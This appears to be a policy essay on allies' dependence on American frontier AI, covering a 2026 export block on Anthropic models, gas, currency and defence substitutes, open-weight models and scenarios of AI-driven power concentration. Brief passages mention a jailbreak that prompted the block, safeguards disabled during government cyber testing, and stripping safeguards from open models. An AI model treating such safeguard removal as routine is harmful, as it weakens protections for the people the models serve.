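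European governments had decided to join Pax Silica before the block. Their representatives approved joining on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released the models, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The block therefore did not push the EU into joining, though the timing makes it look that way, and it did not keep the EU out.

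The terms are better evidence of the EU's bargaining power. France withdrew its objection to the initiative after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, also wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models. This was his main request, and he did not get it, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. Europe thus received assurances about a machine that only it makes, but no guarantee of access to the models it has to buy. Critics of the deal, in The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, argue that it ties Europe to technology on American terms. Defenders reply that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips alone and will have more influence over the rules as a member.

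### Controls on frontier models since June

The formal control has ended, but the government still has a say in who gets the strongest models first. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. In early July Washington was still deciding which NATO allies could use Mythos, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). By 10 September the EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

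Reiners wrote in October that controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit. That is hard to reconcile with the end of the export controls and the EU's access in September. The claim is closer to the truth for informal controls, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 although no law required it to. The export rule that BIS issued in November covers renting advanced chips and does not restrict the use of models.

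Informal control is harder for allies to challenge because there is no published rule. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, objects that the limits also shut out allied safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what the models can do. The delay had a plausible security purpose, since every extra user of Mythos is another possible source of leaks.

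### What 18 days can prove

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. They describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, without notice and "without regard to alliances". The record supports them on each point. The order required a licence for every foreign person, whether from an allied or a rival country, and Britain did not win an exemption despite Starmer's appeal.

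Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. He describes the order as a rushed response to a reported jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that a government trying to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than making its most profitable companies shut off their services. His reading fits the facts that other agencies did not review the order and that the administration reversed it once Anthropic had a new filter.

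Some observers suspected that the real target was Anthropic. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI's limits two weeks later count against the idea of an attack on Anthropic, although OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order with penalties.

American officials have offered allies little reassurance. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, dismissed Europe's pursuit of "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology it relies on, as backward and counterproductive. Reiners, who also wants a Western alliance built on American AI, points out that Helberg did not address why Europeans want digital sovereignty. If Washington never meant to use its control as leverage, it could easily have answered their concern by promising continued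 access. Its refusal may mean that it does intend to use that leverage, or just that it is reluctant to give up any means of responding to the next security scare.

The episode is weak evidence of coercion because Washington asked its allies for nothing, so it cannot show whether a government would change its policy to keep a model. It is much better evidence about the earlier steps of the dependency argument. The United States could cut off every foreign user in one evening, and allies had no way to restore access. In 1982 European engineers already had the General Electric designs they needed for the Siberian pipeline, but customers of Fable 5 had nothing comparable because the model never left Anthropic's control.

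Reiners is right that shutting off everyone was self-destructive, but a coercive order would probably target one country. Such an order would be easier to carry out, because AI companies already refuse customers in some places, and it would leave American users alone. Anthropic had to disconnect Americans because it could not tell which users were foreign, but companies may get better at this. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommends that they work out which of their users are foreign nationals in case of further controls.

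An order against one company's models would still put limited pressure on other countries as long as customers could switch to another company's models. To cause a serious loss, the US government would have to restrict several American developers at once, and the GPT-5.6 request shows that it can influence more than one. Even then, the threat would be weaker against a country that could use Chinese models.

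The slow sharing of Mythos is better evidence of possible leverage than the shutdown is. Approved American organisations had Mythos 5 from 26 June, while allies waited for decisions in Washington, and the wait did not harm American users. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration also rejects Europe's rules on AI. If it offered earlier access to governments that relaxed those rules, or delayed access for those that refused, that would be a much better test of whether dependence on AI models makes allies comply.

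## How dependent states respond, and what independence costs

The governments that waited for Mythos 5 had no comparable model of their own. If dependent states can find or build substitutes at a bearable price, they can refuse the dominant state's next demand, and the dependency argument becomes much weaker. Countries have tried to do without dominant suppliers of gas, money, weapons and AI, with very different results.

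### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a good test of what independence costs because economists published forecasts before it happened. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia. On 7 March the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that a sudden halt would lower German output by 1% to 3% in the first year, compared with a year of normal supplies. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6% to 12%. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models, and Germany kept importing Russian gas.

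Russia cut gas flows to Germany through the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, in June 2022 and stopped them on 31 August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries and used about 20% less overall. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output of chemicals, glass and similar goods fell by up to 20%, but factories that needed them could import them, and total industrial production hardly changed. The economy grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

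A simple model explains why the damage was limited. It treats output as a combination of gas and everything else:

**Output = [(1 − s) + s × g^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

The effect of losing gas depends on σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace it. If they cannot replace it (σ = 0), losing 20% of the gas cuts production by 20%. If σ is just 0.05, Moll and colleagues calculate a loss of only 2.7%, which corresponds to gas making up about 1% of production costs. But the same calculation gives a loss of about 43% if 55% of the gas disappears and no other supply replaces it. Using less gas therefore caused little loss of output only because imports filled most of the gap.

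Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own prediction. The economist Tom Krebs, who had warned of a possible 12% loss, interprets the result differently. In *The Energy Crisis in Germany* (2023), he compared the economy with what five research institutes had forecast before the invasion. A year later, output was 4.3% below forecast and real wages were 3.4% below. The same method gives output losses of 2.5% for the pandemic and 5.8% for the financial crisis. Germany's net energy import bill also rose from €70 billion to €137 billion, a loss of about 2% of national income that output figures do not capture.

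The 4.3% figure is probably too high for the cut-off alone, because the institutes had expected an unusually strong recovery from the pandemic and the comparison includes every other effect of the war. But growth of 2% does not show that the crisis did little damage, since the economy might have grown much faster without it. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, also see signs of lasting damage, with output in early 2024 about 7% below its pre-pandemic trend. Even on the critics' figures, Germany's losses were those of a serious recession, not the collapse that industry leaders had predicted.

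Krebs attributes Germany's escape partly to luck. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany's gas stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter. They calculate that the stores would still have been about 25% full if Russian supplies had ended in March 2022 and people had used the same amount of gas. Germany was also rich enough to outbid others. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not afford many of the shipments they needed that year, and both had power cuts.

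According to Moll and colleagues, Germany rejected an embargo before the cut-off and seemed softer on sanctions and aid to Ukraine, partly because it feared that Russia would retaliate by stopping the gas. If they are right that German leaders overestimated the danger, Russia got some compliance from a threat that was weaker than it looked. A government acts on its estimate of how well it could manage without its supplier, and it may not find out whether that estimate is right until the supply stops.

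### From Russian gas to American gas

The European Union cut its imports of Russian gas by 75% between 2021 and 2025, according to LNG Industry's *IEEFA*, a summary of work by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis. Much of the replacement was liquefied natural gas (LNG) shipped from the United States. American LNG now provides about a quarter of the EU's gas. Piria, Szulecki and Lentschig (2026) calculate in *Europe's diversification paradox* that the United States supplied 62% of the LNG imported by the EU, Norway and their closest partners in the first half of 2026. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, puts the American share of LNG delivered directly to Germany at more than 90%.

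Russia could exploit Europe's dependence on its gas more easily than the United States could. Bruegel's *Dependence on fossil fuels, not on the United States, is Europe’s worry* (2026) points out that the Russian state controls gas exports, while private American companies choose their own customers. Europe can also replace gas delivered by ship more easily than gas delivered by pipeline. American exporters would struggle to sell the gas elsewhere, partly because Chinese tariffs keep them out of China. Bruegel therefore expects an American cut-off to raise prices around the world without leaving Europe physically short of gas.

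Piria and colleagues think the US government could still restrict supplies by pressing exporters to withhold gas and paying them for lost sales. They note that the Trump administration has already spent billions of dollars persuading developers to abandon offshore wind projects. Bruegel's argument also holds only if other sellers have gas to spare, and the war with Iran has since stopped most deliveries from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

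A dispute over methane rules suggests that Washington can use Europe's dependence on American gas to win concessions without cutting supplies. In April 2026 the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned of a "long, cold and costly winter" unless the EU suspended or weakened its rules on methane leaks. In July the European Commission suspended penalties under those rules until 2029, and Puzder soon asked for more. European gas importers had also objected to the rules, so the warning may not have been decisive.

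Europe also still buys some of its gas from Russia, its old supplier. It adopted a law in January 2026 to end these imports by late 2027, but Piria and colleagues found that they rose by 14% in the first half of the year.

### Gold, the yuan and the dollar

Countries have moved away from the dollar much more slowly than Germany left Russian gas. The dollar's share of official reserves slipped from 57.2% to 56.7% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to EconoTimes, while Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) reports that holdings of euros rose. The dollar's share can fall without any central bank selling dollars. If central banks held $57 billion in dollars and $43 billion in other currencies, a 10% rise in those currencies against the dollar would bring its share below 55%. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s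 Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates explained most of a similar fall a year earlier.

Much of the apparently larger shift toward gold reflects its rising price. At the end of 2025, gold made up 27% of official reserves, more than US government bonds at 22% (Xinhua's *Gold surpasses U.S. Treasuries, euro in global official reserves* (2026)). Its price had risen by about 30% in 2024 and 60% in 2025 (Digital Watch's *ECB says gold now exceeds US Treasuries in official reserves*). At late 2023 prices, the same gold would have made up about 15%. All dollar assets together were still the largest part of reserves, at 42% (The Northern Miner's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries in global reserve shift*).

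Central banks bought more gold than usual after Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. A foreign government cannot freeze gold that a country keeps at home. The ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) puts purchases at more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025. The largest buyer in 2025 was Poland, a close American ally with little reason to expect American sanctions. It probably wanted protection against war and financial turmoil. Gold can also help in a crisis. Turkey sold or lent out about 130 tonnes to support its currency after the war in the Middle East began.

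The main alternative for payments is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), through which banks settle payments in yuan. The ECB reports that activity on it rose by more than a third in the days around the start of that war. Some ships reportedly used it to pay for passage through the Strait of Hormuz. A rise over a few days is weak evidence of lasting use. Many banks also still send instructions for CIPS payments through Swift.

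China itself has not left the dollar. The Council on Foreign Relations article on reserves puts the dollar's share of Chinese commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad at about 70%, above the 55% that China last disclosed for its official reserves, in 2019. Reserve managers elsewhere say they want to diversify: in a June 2026 survey reported by La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026), 5% planned to add dollars, 16% euros and 32% gold. These are only intentions, and earlier predictions of the dollar's decline have often been wrong.

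### European rearmament

Replacing American protection would cost far more than replacing Russian gas. In 2025 the economists Alexandr Burilkov and Guntram Wolff estimated that Europe would need about 300,000 more soldiers and an extra €250 billion a year to deter Russia without the United States. The extra money is roughly half of what NATO's European members spent on defence in 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, estimated that replacing the American forces assigned to Europe would cost about $1 trillion, including 25 years of running costs.

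Governments have begun to pay for greater independence. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of national income by 2035, though Spain said it would spend less. The EU is lending members €150 billion for weapons, and at least 65% of the components by value must come from Europe or Ukraine.

Higher spending can deepen dependence if the money buys American weapons. SIPRI found that the United States supplied 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported in 2020–24, up from 52% in 2015–19. But import figures leave out what countries buy from their own manufacturers. Counting those purchases, the IISS estimated that 52% of European members' spending on major equipment between February 2022 and September 2024 went to European systems and 34% to American ones.

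Denmark's choices in 2025, during the dispute over Greenland, show how hard it is to switch away from American weapons. In September Denmark chose a French-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot. A month later it ordered 16 more F-35s, because it already had the aircraft and Europe does not make an equivalent stealth fighter. Europe may be rich enough to afford Burilkov and Wolff's sum, but satellites, stealth aircraft and trained crews take a decade or more to build up, and European governments would remain exposed to American pressure until then.

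### What national AI programmes can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski's article on the June block gives some of the costs of training a frontier AI model. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses 130 to 180 megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, or 2.4 a year since 2016. At those rates, if a state matched the leaders once and then kept its budget constant, they would be spending 14 to 43 times as much as it did after three years.

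Training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computation needed roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than $10 million in 2026. A determined government can so build something like an earlier generation of models, but the leaders also benefit from better algorithms and spend more.

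Woodward and Rogoyski therefore separate training at the frontier from forms of control that a smaller state can afford:

| What the state would control | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and deployment | Laws on which data models may use, and the power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal work |
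| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Staff who can evaluate and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training at the frontier | Huge data centres, scarce researchers and a new model every year or so | Billions of dollars, rising each year |

Even the largest national AI programmes have not removed the dependence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still uses American chips. About 70% of the national projects that CNAS tracked have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

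An older model is still useful. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much of the work of defending computer networks, such as sorting alerts and checking code, does not need the best model. Losing access to the best model would do the most harm where attackers have a stronger model than the defender.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that runs AI models at home still needs good ones. It can download open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, and foreign governments cannot switch off the copies on its computers. These copies resemble the General Electric designs that European engineers already held in 1982, except that the copies fall behind as newer models appear.

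In July 2026 British and American government testers measured the gap on cyber tasks using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it did better than earlier open models but worse than the leading American ones:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 software flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
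| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Both sides have since released newer models. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers also switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot disable. For an ally without access to Mythos, the alternative to Kimi K3 is the filtered version on public sale, so the gap in what such a defender can use may be smaller than the table suggests.

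A country with its own copy of an open AI model still needs the chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 connected AI chips. Most of the best chips are American designs, so Washington could limit a country's ability to run a Chinese model even though Washington cannot withdraw the model itself. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, which helps attackers as much as defenders.

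A country that relies on open Chinese models also needs China to keep publishing them. Beijing could restrict future models, and the United States might restrict the use of existing ones. After reports in July that Washington was considering such restrictions, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia jointly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about the Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store copies now and keep enough computers to run them. Stored copies would protect a country against a sudden cut-off, but they would become less useful every month.

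### What allied publics think

Voters have to pay for independence, and surveys suggest that many distrust the United States but still think they need it. In March 2025 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, surveyed 2,117 Australian adults. Only 36% trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down 20 percentage points from a year earlier. But 80% said the alliance was important for Australia's security, about the same share as before.

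Pew Research Center found a similar tension in Canada when it surveyed more than 28,000 people in 24 countries between January and April 2025. The United States was named as the country's most important ally by 55% of Canadians and as its greatest threat by 59%. In November 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations surveyed nearly 26,000 people in 21 countries. In the EU countries surveyed, 16% regarded the United States as an ally and about half regarded it as a necessary partner.

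These answers weaken Lake's view that subordinate states accept their protector's authority as legitimate, since people can support an alliance because they see no alternative. But the answers date from tense periods over tariffs and Greenland, and opinion recovered after earlier disputes, such as the one over Iraq in 2003. Distrust also doesn't show how much tax people would pay to leave the alliance.

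### Pooling or going alone

Dependent states can share the cost of a substitute. The EU plans four or five AI data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski estimate SpaceXAI already has at one American site, Colossus 2. Sharing the cost could therefore bring Europe close to the scale of a single leading developer, which few of its members could reach alone. But the chips would be foreign, the sites would be in different countries, and the American site is due to grow to a million chips.

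Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is an encouraging precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its own system, GPS, less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis. The EU spent billions of euros on Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as duplication that credible promises might have prevented. But most new phones can use several of these systems together, which improves accuracy, so some of the money bought a better service as well as protection against losing GPS.

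Middle powers can also pool their bargaining strength. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, counting the EU as one. It found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most therefore have few rules to trade for guaranteed access. Schwab and colleagues also discuss the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks the pursuit of AI sovereignty could leave these states on a "permanent periphery" and that they would do better to govern how people use AI.

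There is little sign so far of the "doom loop" that Clayton and colleagues describe, in which each country that leaves a shared system prompts others to leave. Europe replaced Russian gas with gas bought on the world market, central banks have added gold while keeping most of their dollars, and national AI programmes run on American chips. Countries that have built alternatives, as with satellite navigation, have mostly kept using the original system too.

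The lack of fragmentation has two possible explanations. Countries may have found that small, cheap alternatives give them enough protection, as Clayton and colleagues hoped, or they may want to leave but find it too expensive, as the costs of replacing American forces and frontier models suggest. The first explanation fits payments better, because even a partial alternative lets a country complete its most urgent transactions. The second fits defence and frontier AI better, because a small substitute cannot do what the original does.

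## Whether advanced AI would concentrate power further

Countries that cannot build their own frontier models are vulnerable if the leaders pull further ahead. Several writers expect this, and think AI will concentrate power in four ways. The leading country could extend its lead in computing power and AI models, its economy could outgrow all others, its armed forces could become unbeatable, and it could stop needing its allies. Researchers can measure parts of this argument today, but other parts rest on modelling, whose results depend on its assumptions, or on guesses about systems that nobody has built.

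| How AI could concentrate power | Measured | Modelled | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and models | Where the chips are; how long a task AI can finish | How much extra chips speed up research | A lead that widens by itself |
| Economic growth | Past growth and catching up | Shares of world output at assumed growth rates | Growth of 30% a year or more |
| Military power | Scores in simulated cyberattacks | How a race between two powers might end | A strike that disarms a nuclear power |
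| Less need for allies | What allies supply today | Very little | How much of that AI could replace |

### Computing power and models

Compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, is the easiest of these to count. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), the United States hosted just under 75% of all advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined American and Chinese share at about 90%, which suggests that China had around 15% and all other countries about 10%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported major AI clusters.

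The American lead over China may have grown since then. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had about seven times as much compute as China. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. These estimates probably use different methods, so the trend is less certain than the size of the lead.

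Estimates of AI sites' computing capacity are rough. Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs to work out how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it had installed. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has already.

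The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a ninefold lead in compute equals about 22 months of growth. But Wang puts the best American models only six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies make up more than half of their hardware disadvantage, probably in large part by copying. Most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

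Whether six to nine months is a long time depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" was about one hour in March 2025. It now reaches up to 27 hours and doubles about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's is then:

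**Ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)**

| Follower's lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months (METR's estimate in early 2025) | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

When the leader's model can finish a 27-hour task, a model seven months behind can finish one of about seven hours. The ratio between the two has nearly doubled since early 2025, even if the follower is no further behind in time. This ratio looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, which keeps the ratio for a seven-month lag between about 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons are much less certain, but errors that affect every model equally cancel out of the ratio.

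The formula doesn't measure what the extra hours are worth. A hospital using AI to write letters loses nothing by being seven months behind, but a bank may lose a great deal if its attackers have the 27-hour model and it has the seven-hour one. The follower also gets today's best model in seven months, unless the gap grows.

More compute could widen a country's lead in AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because running more experiments at once does not speed up research proportionally. The United States could also run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model as China, giving it about nine times as many AI workers.

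If AI does most of the research that improves AI, a small lead might compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, and that this rules out the view that scarce computing power would cancel any benefit from the extra labour. But computing power could still become the limit later, and he calls an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating, far from inevitable.

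Outsiders can check little of this. Davidson was reacting to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A British or Japanese minister therefore has to rely on a summary to judge whether the American lead is compounding.

The American lead could also shrink quickly. Parrack warns that China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing model weights (the parameters that make a trained model work), and that the companies are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so. More of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations (about 37%) than for American ones (32%), according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Why America Wins*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect American chips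 to decide the outcome if the intelligence explosion comes in 2027 or 2028. They concede that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s, when China may make enough good chips of its own.

Most client states would be in much the same position whichever country won. A Chinese recovery would help them by adding a second supplier, but it would not bring them any closer to having an AI model of their own.

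### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which opened gaps like this one, and sets out the administration's plans for American dominance in AI.

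Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of the others' combined, and that ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The country passes half of world output in the fifth year and reaches 90%, a ratio of 9, after about 14 years.

The arithmetic is simple, so the results depend on the assumptions. In the table, the leader always grows at 30%, while what happens to the other countries varies.

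| Growth in other countries | Leader's share after 14 years |
|---|---|
| 3% a year throughout | 90% |
| 15% a year throughout | 65% |
| 3% for five years, then 30% | 52% |
| 3% for two years, then 30% | 35% |
| 3% for seven months, then 30% | 28% |

Extreme concentration therefore requires other countries to stay shut out of the new growth for many years. If they followed after seven months, about how far Chinese models trail American ones, the leader's share of world output would rise by three percentage points. No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year, and one that doubled every two and a half years would have to build power stations and factories at the same pace.

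Countries can also grow richer while their share of world output falls. Even in the first row, the other countries end up about 50% richer than they started, though the leader is 39 times richer. Their loss would be political, because a country whose customers and suppliers made up a tenth of the world economy would have little power to threaten others, and few would need its consent.

The most careful argument that advanced AI would concentrate power further is *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a paper by the research group Forethought that describes itself as speculative. It starts from the idea that machines able to do both mental and physical work would let a country turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a country eight times as large as another grows eight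 times as fast. The largest economy then ends up with nearly all of the world's output, even if every country gets AI on the same day.

Trade changes that result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces 25% of world output, so the rest of the world, with 75%, would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

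Forethought's main reason for doubt is that other countries might catch up by copying. After the Second World War, Japan and South Korea grew faster than the United States by adopting what others had already invented. AI might spread the same way, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American company would earn most from its model by using it to tell German workers how to build better machines in German factories, and those machines would then be in Germany. A single American seller could charge nearly the full value of this advice, but competing sellers would have to undercut each other, and the German firms might keep most of the gain.

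The first of those outcomes resembles the bank in Clayton and colleagues' model, which keeps only what it could earn elsewhere. Client states therefore have a strong interest in having several rival suppliers, even if all are American. But Washington can restrict several companies at once, as OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 in June 2026 suggested.

The United States could outgrow the rest of the world only if its government stopped American companies from making such sales. Forethought doubts that the government could do this alone, or that American voters would want to shut out other democracies. It thinks the United States is more likely to form a bloc with its allies and try to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter on the same essay at LessWrong, an online forum, replies that secrets will leak much less once AI systems hold them instead of people. That may be so, but customers could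 still take apart any machine they bought.

Even allies inside the bloc would have reason to worry. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, though Forethought thinks a shared ideology or enforceable promises could prevent this. A small ally would be relying on those promises when the larger members least needed its help.

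### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general technology through their whole economy, rather than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across many trades, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

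If AI follows the pattern in Ding's theory, the country that trains the best model could fall behind one that puts a slightly worse model into every factory. China may be trying to do that. Chinese developers are competing on things other than the most capable model, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest in applications because China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. A client state could also gain a great deal by adopting AI quickly, but it could become more dependent, because a country that has rebuilt its factories around a foreign model would lose more if the supplier cut it off.

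Technology has never spread to everyone equally, as the case of Mali shows. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, expects AI to widen the gaps between three groups: the United States and China, rich countries that adopt it quickly, and the rest.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), uses a model to compare Ding's view with the view that an AI lead compounds. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, use and hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and profits pay for more chips, while copying and the time needed to build things counteract these effects. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely differing parameter values because nobody knows the right ones. The follower caught up in some simulations, but in others even a modest lead grew into near-total dominance. This could happen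 through use and reinvestment alone, without AI that improves itself.

In the simulations, the follower's own policies made the most difference while the gap was still small. If leads grew through use and reinvestment, acting early could delay or prevent dominance, but an intelligence explosion was hard to stop once it had begun. The simulations cannot show which of these would happen in reality. They also assume that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. The first assumption probably makes dominance look more likely than it is, since a leader that still needs human workers has to keep hiring and trading.

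### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect such a lead think it would come about. AI would first speed up AI research until rivals could no longer catch up, then speed up weapons research. The leader might learn to find submarines, disable a rival's command systems by cyberattack or build thousands of missile interceptors.

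Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and months to dig in. An American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

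A lead of some months in AI might not open such a gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a lead of seven months would equal about six years of progress at the normal rate. Matching the gap of 1991 would take a lead of two to three years. Aschenbrenner expects a shorter and sharper acceleration, in which a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. His conclusion follows only if that happens and the army can build the new weapons in time.

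Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that nuclear states have countermeasures that even a superintelligent opponent would struggle to overcome. A country can deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive to destroy a few cities. Fearon and others also point out that brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production.

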